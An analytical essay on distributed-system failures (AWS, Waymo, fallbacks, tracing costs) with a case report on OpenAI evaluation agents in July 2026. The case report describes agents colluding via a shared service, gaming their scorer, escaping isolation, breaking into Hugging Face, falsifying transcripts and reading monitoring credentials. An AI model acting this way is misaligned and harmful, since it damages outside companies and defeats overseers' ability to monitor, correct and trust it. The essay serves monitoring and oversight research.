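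The classification is partly a matter of judgement, since many reports leave out the details that would settle it, and the researchers mark several cases as only plausible. One entry, a database cluster running at 10 to 30 per cent of capacity, arguably should not count, because it recovered by itself once the trigger had gone and the researchers give it as an example of a stable system.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom of metastable failures, which arise when parts of a system disturb one another as each tries to stabilise itself. In their model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and clients retry every four steps. After a long enough surge, the server spends much of its time acknowledging retries of requests it has already served. Increasing the delay between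 retries fixes this, but serving original requests before retries works better because it avoids the extra waiting. Neither remedy involves turning clients away.

They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. An operator who watched only for slow responses could have missed it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in under three. The outage began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

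| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | They have repaired key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the address records |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and start restarting the server-management system |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system is working again; a network backlog starts to build |
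| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects faulty health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of servers |
| 10:36 a.m. | The network backlog is gone |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates can continue if one or two copies fail.

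That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

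The fault lay in how two working copies interacted, so keeping three copies, which protects against a broken machine, did not prevent it. An operator watching only the Planner, the closest thing this group had to a leader, would have seen it producing new plans as usual.

The second stage looks like a metastable failure, though AWS calls it "congestive collapse". A management system holds a lease on each physical server, which is a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to re-establish so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. This kept the system overloaded even though the database had recovered. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited incoming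 work and restarted machines, which emptied the queues.

Recovery then caused further problems. New virtual servers started before they received their network settings, which were stuck in a backlog. Some of these servers failed automatic health checks, passed, and failed again. The extra checking overloaded the health-check system, which began to take whole zones out of service, including working capacity. Turning off this protective mechanism, which was acting on bad information, fixed the problem.

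Parts of the service degraded gracefully. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. AWS also limited background jobs on one of its services to keep capacity for requests that someone was waiting on.

The operators also had an incomplete view of the failure. They took 50 minutes to find the first cause, and some of their internal tools were down. Customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. But the system failed only partially. It kept responding with wrong information, so the site locked out legitimate users.

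AWS's planned fixes include a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The company is also building a test of lease recovery, for which it had no procedure.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area when a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Some of the cars stopped at dark signals and asked remote staff for confirmation.

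Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company introduced this request during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that it had worked in smaller power cuts. With few cars and few dark signals, a request takes a few moments of somebody's attention. In December, hundreds of cars followed the same rule in a city with dark signals along its main roads, and the resulting backlog added to the congestion.

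Fast Company reviewed hundreds of pages of city records, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out and the robotaxis froze") summarises the findings in Ukrainian. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 of them from the road. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times, spending almost three hours on the calls. These figures are second-hand, though the count of stops reportedly came out at a public hearing.

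There were nearly 1,600 long stops, or about two for each car in the local fleet. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The two figures are compatible, and a reader needs both to judge how the fleet performed that day.

Two other problems probably made the jam worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car can't get help without a connection. Waymo mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much the network failure mattered. Robotaxis also blocked one another. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

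This could have become a feedback loop, in which stuck cars made junctions confusing and caused more cars to request help. The evidence doesn't establish that it did, or that the jam would have outlasted the power cut. Waymo ended the episode by shedding load. It paused the service, directed cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

Waymo's main fix is to send all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also means fewer human checks. The fix addresses only the kind of emergency that has already happened. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi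 Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### When every member falls back at once

Amazon had a similar failure around 2001, which an engineer recounts in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. The retail website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. The speeds came from a supply-chain database that couldn't keep up with the traffic, so each web server got its own cache. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

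Amazon's web servers got shipping speeds from caches and queried the database directly if a cache failed. This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. That took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

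The web servers and the cars both had fallbacks that made sense for one member, because a database can spare capacity for one server and a remote operator can spare a minute for one car. But both fallbacks relied on a shared resource, and in both cases a common cause made all the members need it at the same time.

It is easy to underestimate how sharply requests for help rise when many cars need it at once. Suppose 800 cars each need remote help 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another. On average, 8 cars need help at any moment, and a staff of 20 is almost always enough. If a power cut makes 20 per cent of the cars need help at once, 160 are waiting for those 20 people. An operator looking at the ordinary record of requests would have had no reason to hire eight times as many staff.

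Testing one member doesn't reveal the problem either. According to the AWS article, a simulated cache failure would not have exposed Amazon's mistake, because it took failures on many machines to trigger it. Telemetry from a single car would have shown that it met an unclear situation, stopped and asked for help as intended. The warning sign was the number of unanswered requests across the fleet.

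A designer can check whether a fallback would strain shared resources by asking what happens to each resource if every member falls back at once. When Google Search servers return less accurate results that take less computation, each one lowers the total load. Amazon's web servers instead increased the load on the database when they fell back, and Waymo's cars increased the demand for both staff and road space.

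Amazon's engineers now avoid fallbacks almost entirely. They prefer to make the normal path more reliable, or to run both paths all the time so that neither is untested when it is needed. They also send data out before it is needed. For example, AWS gives its virtual servers security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so an interruption in issuing new ones does no immediate harm. Waymo's plan to tell its cars about power cuts is similar.

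The advice applies only partly to vehicles. A web page can leave out a shipping speed, but a car at a dark junction has to do something, and stopping is often the safest thing a single car can do. The limit that AWS plans for its load balancers suggests controlling how many members may use the fallback in one place. A fleet might do this by routing cars around a district once several have stopped there.

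### Robotaxi stoppages in 2026

The Wuhan stoppage in spring 2026 had a different cause, a "system malfunction" that halted more than 100 of Baidu's cars, but help was insufficient there too. One passenger told Chinese media that a screen in the car promised staff within fiveminutes but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times. The passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Other passengers were afraid to step into the traffic on the ring road. The police reported no injuries.

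Sending someone within five minutes is a reasonable plan for one stopped car, but when a hundred stop in one evening, it presumably takes far more people than a company keeps on hand. Stopping in lane was also a poor fallback on a road like that, even for one car. Baidu made no immediate comment, so neither the fault nor the reason for the delay is public.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Separately that weekend, one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Gridlock rather than dark traffic signals caused the stoppage, so it didn't test the changes Waymo made after December. The failures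 still had a common cause, because cars waiting in the same jam run down their batteries at about the same time.

GSMinfo reports that the San Francisco mayor's office considers the cars reliable in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. The city has responded by using digital boundaries to keep them away from large events, a kind of load shedding by district. The fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars, so rules that suit its current size may soon need revising again.

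### Who writes the accounts

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the companies responsible. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers, but not for smaller failures. A failure that load shedding stopped in its first minute is unlikely to be reported anywhere. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that protective mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. That is plausible, but they give no counts. The 2022 survey records how often engineers used load shedding to end an outage, but not how often load shedding prevented one.

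Operators also choose what to include in their accounts of failures. AWS explains the race between two of its programs in detail, down to the minute. Waymo mentions the backlog but not how many requests it received, how many staff it had or how long the cars waited. It also attributes the pause in service to the continuing power cut and officials' advice to stay off the streets. According to GSMinfo's summary, the mayor struggled to reach the company and then wrote to its co-chief executive to demand the pause. The two accounts are compatible, but they give different impressions of who was in control.

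Outside measurements can check some of this. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) uses the company's own monitoring of services across the internet, which can show when a service became unreachable but not which program deleted a record. City records are another check, though they probably err in the opposite direction, because dispatchers log cars that block ambulances but have no reason to log cars that cross a dark junction without trouble.

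## A case report on OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found each other through a shared service that supplies software packages. They used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents got beyond their test environment, and about 700 joined the attack.

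Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers events from April to the clean-up in July. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. It reconstructs what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response from the investigation, and let the company redact any non-public information.

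The trouble usually started with broken tasks, in which the agents could not get in through the specified flaw. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, a check that OpenAI was not actually running. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked.

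### The signals in order

OpenAI's staff and tools noticed the agents' activity several times before the attack.

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
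| 5 July | An alert followed an outage that heavy agent traffic had caused in the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
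| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders compared their evidence with Hugging Face's | OpenAI connected the two incidents and blocked the evaluation completely |

The first signal came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the second two weeks before. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

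The match on 20 July depended on records from both companies, and neither could have traced the whole attack from its own logs. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### Where the information stopped

In the June alert, the tool detected the scanning, and responders correctly traced it to the agents and their message board. People who could have asked for the run to stop received this information and decided that it didn't need to stop.

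Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of what the agents' messages meant. The responders repaired a compromised server, which is the normal remedy for a security problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it also first understood the later attack mainly as a security issue. Agents that cooperate across unrelated tasks do not fit that category well, and repairing a server does not change their behaviour.

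Between 8 and 19 July, the problem was instead that nothing was checking the agents' transcripts, which contained ample evidence of what they were doing. The transcripts recorded the agents' written reasoning along with their actions, and the reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but it had concentrated them on agents that help its staff write code, not on research runs like these.

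The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were incomplete. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost recent activity when an agent's computing environment reset. Many agents also used the same login for the shared service until early July, so login records alone would not have identified which agent did what.

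These gaps made the incident harder to reconstruct, but they don't explain why OpenAI responded late. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That seems right for the period after 8 July, but in May and June people had enough information to ask harder questions.

The agents did not alert a human either. An automated search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but none did. One agent that saw an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but it addressed this to the other agents on the message board.

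### Whether watching the leader would have been enough

The group had no appointed leader, but one agent soon became a coordinator. It joined the board on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after another agent had created the board. The board's creator was running out of budget and handed over its notes. The coordinator then divided the work of fooling the scorer among other agents, which often delegated parts of it.

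Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent.

An operator who read this agent's transcript on 9 July would have learned, almost two days before the break-in, that isolated agents were communicating and trying to cheat. Monitoring this one agent could have been enough to raise an alarm, but nobody could have known in advance to choose it. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and this one had no special role until it met the others.

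The coordinator's transcript would also have been a poor record of the attack. A coordinator's messages show only part of what the other agents are doing, much as the hub in the averaging example reveals only its workers' total. The founder of the board appears to have prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and a different agent found them and later made the first break-in possible. Other agents then took over coordination. The main coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack after it had started, but seems to have lost interest when they produced nothing useful.

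Most agents joined the attack without needing orders. The researchers used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, and only 25 as acting on a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the labels in detail. Agents read about a promising method on the board and tried it themselves. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

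The attack also continued after its leading agents stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The agents that stopped included all eleven that a model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents copied some of Hugging Face's private source code over the next 24 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The group degraded gracefully because the methods and stolen credentials were on the board for any agent to use.

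The shared service was a better place to monitor than any single agent. Ordinary traces miss channels like this, but a recorder on the service would have covered every agent that used it. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, far more than installing software packages would explain. The same storage area held almost 19 million other entries, and fewer than 5 per cent looked like ordinary use on first inspection.

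It would not have covered everything, because the agents had other channels. They had started another board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the shared service during the attack period.

Random inspection might also have worked, though not at first. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents, so suppose it was 30,000 and that staff read 60 transcripts chosen at random. When 53 agents were on the board, the sample would have had about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Once all 1,200 were on it, the chance would have been about 91 per cent, or about 55 per cent if there were 90,000 agents in total. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so staff would have needed a model's help to read even 60.

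### The cost of reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, excluding anyone's time, OpenAI's own investigation, and routine monitoring, which an operator pays for whether or not anything goes wrong.

Finding the right transcripts was much of the difficulty. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of the methods used. To check how complete this set was, the researchers drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. The set contained only about 25 to 30 per cent of the attack-related activity.

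For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July. This much simpler search returned almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers then repeated their check with 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six. They estimate that the combined set holds a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

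Searching by shared resource finds more of the agents involved than searching for known signs of an attack, because it also finds agents that contributed in ways nobody had thought to look for. The researchers discovered only from this larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They call these agents "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one write-up did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

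GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and about 5 per cent of the agents ran on it. Most of the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The researchers saw no sign that their analysis agents lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed. The analysis agents may also have shared some blind spots with the agents they reviewed.

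Their broad findings are better supported than the details. The number of messages comes from the board's files, and the researchers confirmed that the transcripts were complete. The findings about motives and the ranking of coordinators depend much more on the analysis agents' judgement.

### False entries in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries that did not match what the agent's computer did. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to recognise. The automated search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, and they cannot rule out subtler falsification.

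OpenAI also describes attempts by agents to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to compare. They are compatible if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the researchers received. OpenAI's search may also have missed the cases the researchers found. Neither report settles the matter, and the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before they published their own.

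It is safest for an operator to treat a transcript as a report that a member may have falsified, and to compare it with a record that the member can't change. The board's files partly served as such a record, because the researchers could match messages there with actions in the transcripts. This check was imperfect because agents tried to delete or edit messages. The researchers found no attempts that succeeded, but they did not examine the period after 13 July, when agents gained wider access.

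Monitoring tools can also become targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Their stated aim was almost always to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. Their reasoning was therefore a useful record in this case, but it may become less useful if agents learn that monitors are reading it.

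### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitors to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover all work where a model can use tools. The monitors check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run the agents and setting a minimum level of monitoring across its research systems.

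Other changes concern how staff respond to problems. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop all runs of one type at once, and a system that ends a run if nobody answers the page. New rules will specify who can order a pause and which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

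OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. A day would also have been long enough to respond, since on 19 July responders began stopping runs within six hours of the alert.

But OpenAI has published no test results to support the claim, and it developed the new system knowing what had happened. It also hasn't given a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged one healthy agent in a thousand, a batch of 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false pages, and staff might start to dismiss them. A page also doesn't guarantee a pause, as the response to the June alert shows.

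In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The account comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, detection had improved a great deal since July, and the delay in stopping a run after detecting a problem had become the greater weakness.

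### How far one incident generalises

After this case, designers can no longer assume that agents launched separately, on separate tasks, will keep working independently. These agents had no shared goal at the start and no planned way to communicate, but within days hundreds of them were working together. An operator whose telemetry treated each run as a separate system would not have seen the group.

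The case is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and many agents had budgets large enough to run for days. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software of its public products. That is the company's own preliminary result, but it suggests the conditions mattered a lot.

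The public record is also an unreliable guide to how often such incidents occur, and a count based on it could be far too low. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* ("California sues OpenAI over cybersecurity violations"), citing NBC News, gives the same figures. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks.

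California's attorney general also argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* ("OpenAI sued over security shortcomings in the development of its AI models"). The signals from May and June partly support this, though they are much easier to interpret in hindsight.

It is even harder to show that a different decision would have prevented the attack. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented it, especially if staff had then investigated why agents on separate tasks were communicating, but without other changes it might only have delayed the attack. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it erased the old message board, but the agents in the next evaluation started a new one within a day.

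## What recording and spare capacity cost

In the days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was storing transcripts that showed what its agents were doing, but nothing was reading them. This can happen partly because recording language-model agents has become cheap, while examining the records is still expensive.

### The volume of records

A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 members have 45 pairs and 1,200 have 719,400. Most pairs never communicate, so the pair count is a poor guide to the volume of data. The roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident exchanged a little over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. The pair count matters more to an analyst working out which members could have influenced which.

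Around 2010, Google found that tracing every request made searches in one of its clusters about 16 per cent slower. Tracing one request in 16 slowed them by about 2 per cent, within the measurement error. Google at first traced an average of one request in 1,024. This worked well for busy services, because a problem that occurs once in such a service will occur thousands of times. It could miss rare problems in quiet services, so Google began to adjust the rate to the traffic.

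*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that its tracer added only 0.1 per cent to the time a request took, probably because agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. The average trace took up 4.6 MB, and the largest, from a research agent, about 27 MB. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of storing traces at 50 cents per gigabyte a month. At that price, storing 30,000 traces of average size would cost less than $70 a month.

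That is close to a minimum, because XPerf measures speed and does not yet capture the arguments of tool calls. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured everything that agents left on disk in a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 KB, but a tenth of tasks left 81 MB or more. The system accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that rate, a fleet running 10,000 rounds a day would add about 560 GB daily.

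Much of the recorded data is repetition. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, or 0.4 MB in total. A framework that saved the whole history at every step stored 323 MB, because it saved every earlier reading again each time. Doubling the length of such a run can nearly quadruple the storage.

Operators can remove most of the repetition without losing information. Yu and colleagues stored each distinct piece of content once and replaced the copies with references to it. This cut storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, depending on the framework, and the conversation histories were as complete as before. Operators should try this before sampling, which loses information.

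### Sampling and local summaries

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the task starts. Every member then follows the same decision, so the operator gets complete traces of some tasks and nothing from the others. This adds little overhead, but the decision comes before anyone knows whether the task will fail. It also keeps many near-duplicates. *Gleaner* (2026) describes a ticket-booking benchmark in which about a quarter of the possible request paths account for 82 per cent of traces, so a random sample contains few of the rare paths.

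Tail sampling waits until the task finishes, then keeps the traces that look interesting, such as those with errors or long delays. This is much better at catching known kinds of trouble. But according to *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021), members must send every span to a central service that holds it in memory until the trace is complete. That is manageable for a web request that lasts a second, but an agent's task can last for days. An agent can also fail without an error, which leaves the service no basis for keeping its trace.

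*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) proposes that each machine store its spans in local memory and that the operator collect them only after a trigger, such as an unusually slow response. This avoids most of the network traffic, but the trigger has to fire before the machine overwrites the spans. The method therefore works better for crashes than for wrong answers that customers report a week later.

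All these methods discard data an engineer may later want. Huang and colleagues studied an online shopping system at Alibaba that produced 18.6 to 20.5 petabytes of traces a day. Alibaba used head and tail sampling together, and 27 per cent of its engineers' searches were for traces it had discarded. In one case, the engineers needed requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known then which ones to keep.

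Their alternative keeps a summary of every trace. If 10,000 refunds pass through the same planner, policy, payment and verifier agents, the program on each machine stores that path once, with a compact index of the refunds that followed it. It sends the details that vary, such as amounts and customers, only for sampled traces. The method cut storage to 2.7 per cent of the original volume and network traffic to 4.2 per cent.

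For ordinary software, this is probably the best compromise. It would work less well for language-model agents, because the details that vary between runs are often the ones needed to diagnose a problem. In the biased-analysis example, the Skeptic followed the same path whether or not something was wrong, and only the content of its search result revealed the problem. *ClawTrace* (2026) condenses an agent's session into a summary card and links each sub-agent to the step that started it. These cards are easier to read than raw traces, but an operator should still keep the traces for a while in case the summary leaves out the cause.

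### Reporting by radio

Robots face a tighter limit because they share a radio channel. The robots in O'Keeffe's antibody model record three numbers six times a second. At four bytes per number, that is 576 bits a second from each robot. If they use a low-power radio that carries 250,000 bits a second, a hundred robots within range of one another would take up 23 per cent of the channel, and packet headers and collisions could easily double that. A single robot sending video at 2 million bits a second would exceed the channel's capacity.

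Relaying multiplies the traffic. If 20 robots form a chain back to the base, one report from each takes 210 transmissions instead of 20, because each robot also has to forward the reports of every robot farther from the base.

Energy matters less for robots that drive. Suppose the radio uses 60 milliwatts while it transmits and the motors use 2 watts. The busiest robot in the chain would transmit about 5 per cent of the time, which adds roughly a seventh of one per cent to the power its motors use. The proportion would be much higher for a robot that mostly sits still and listens, since a radio also uses power when it receives. (These are illustrative values, and a real design needs measured ones.)

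A sensible arrangement is for robots to share detailed records with their neighbours and send the operator only alarms and an occasional status report. The operator then depends on the swarm to detect anomalies, which it does unreliably when most robots have the same fault. A short burst of full records from a few randomly chosen robots would give the operator some check on the swarm's reports.

### The price of an automated monitor

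Storing an average XPerf trace costs about a fifth of a cent a month. Investigating the July attack cost about $300 in model credits per transcript, although those transcripts were much longer. Routine monitoring has to cost far less per transcript.

Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) reports that checking a model's output in real time can add over 20 per cent to the cost of running it, and that Anthropic has since cut its overhead from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. Both figures are for Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", models that check conversations for help with dangerous activities such as making chemical or biological weapons.

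The higher figure is an estimate based on token counts. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from the company's chatbot and counted the tokens that the classifiers would have to read and write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the newer system, gives the resulting overhead as 23 per cent.

The old monitoring system judged a reply without looking at the question, so attackers could hide a request in harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in riddles. The first change was to use a classifier that reads both the question and the reply. It had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt but used 50 per cent more compute, which implies a total monitoring overhead of about 35 per cent.

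A small classifier, which costs a third as much as the full one, now reads all exchanges and passes about a tenth of them to the full classifier. If the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, checking 100 exchanges now costs about 43 units (33 for the small classifier and 10 for the full one) instead of 100. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4.

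The researchers then replaced the first check with a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced internally. The probe also helps with the second check. The final system needs less than one-fortieth of the extra computation of the 35 per cent version, which agrees with the figure of about 1 per cent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of screening back to object detection in 2001, when a first layer that needed little computation rejected most images before a more intensive one processed the rest.

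Many operators could not get the overhead that low, because a company that rents a model usually has no access to its internal numbers. Such a company could use the two-stage version, with an overhead of perhaps 6 per cent. The classifier's task is also narrower than monitoring a collective. A classifier can often recognise instructions for a weapon within one exchange, but it may need a whole run, or several agents' runs, to recognise that agents have drifted from their task.

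Smaller monitors could reduce the cost further. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a chip built around small language models, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. It projects that the chip would use 690 times less energy per token than a current Nvidia processor. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and the comparison covers only writing text. A monitor mostly reads text, so the projected saving may not apply.

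Operators may not know what their agents cost. *MAESTRO* found that agent frameworks can fail to pass on token counts, particularly in groups that mix models from different suppliers. Charging reused input at full price also causes errors, and would have overstated costs in ClawTrace by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### False alarms and the people who handle them

Anthropic's newer classifiers flag 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the old ones. An agent makes many model calls per task, so even these low rates can affect many tasks. A monitor that checked 100 calls independently would flag 32 per cent of healthy tasks at least once at the old rate, and 5 per cent at the new one.

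A chatbot can refuse a flagged request on its own, but an agent halfway through a payment may need a person's decision. Suppose a service makes a million model calls a day and each flag takes ten minutes to review. At the new rate, there would be 500 flags a day, which is about 83 hours of work for ten or eleven people. At the old rate, there would be 3,800 flags, enough work for about 80 people.

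Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They cite no survey for the burnout figure, and these analysts do not mainly review AI agents. The figure suggests that staff could burn out if companies add alerts faster than people to review them, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many alerts one person can handle.

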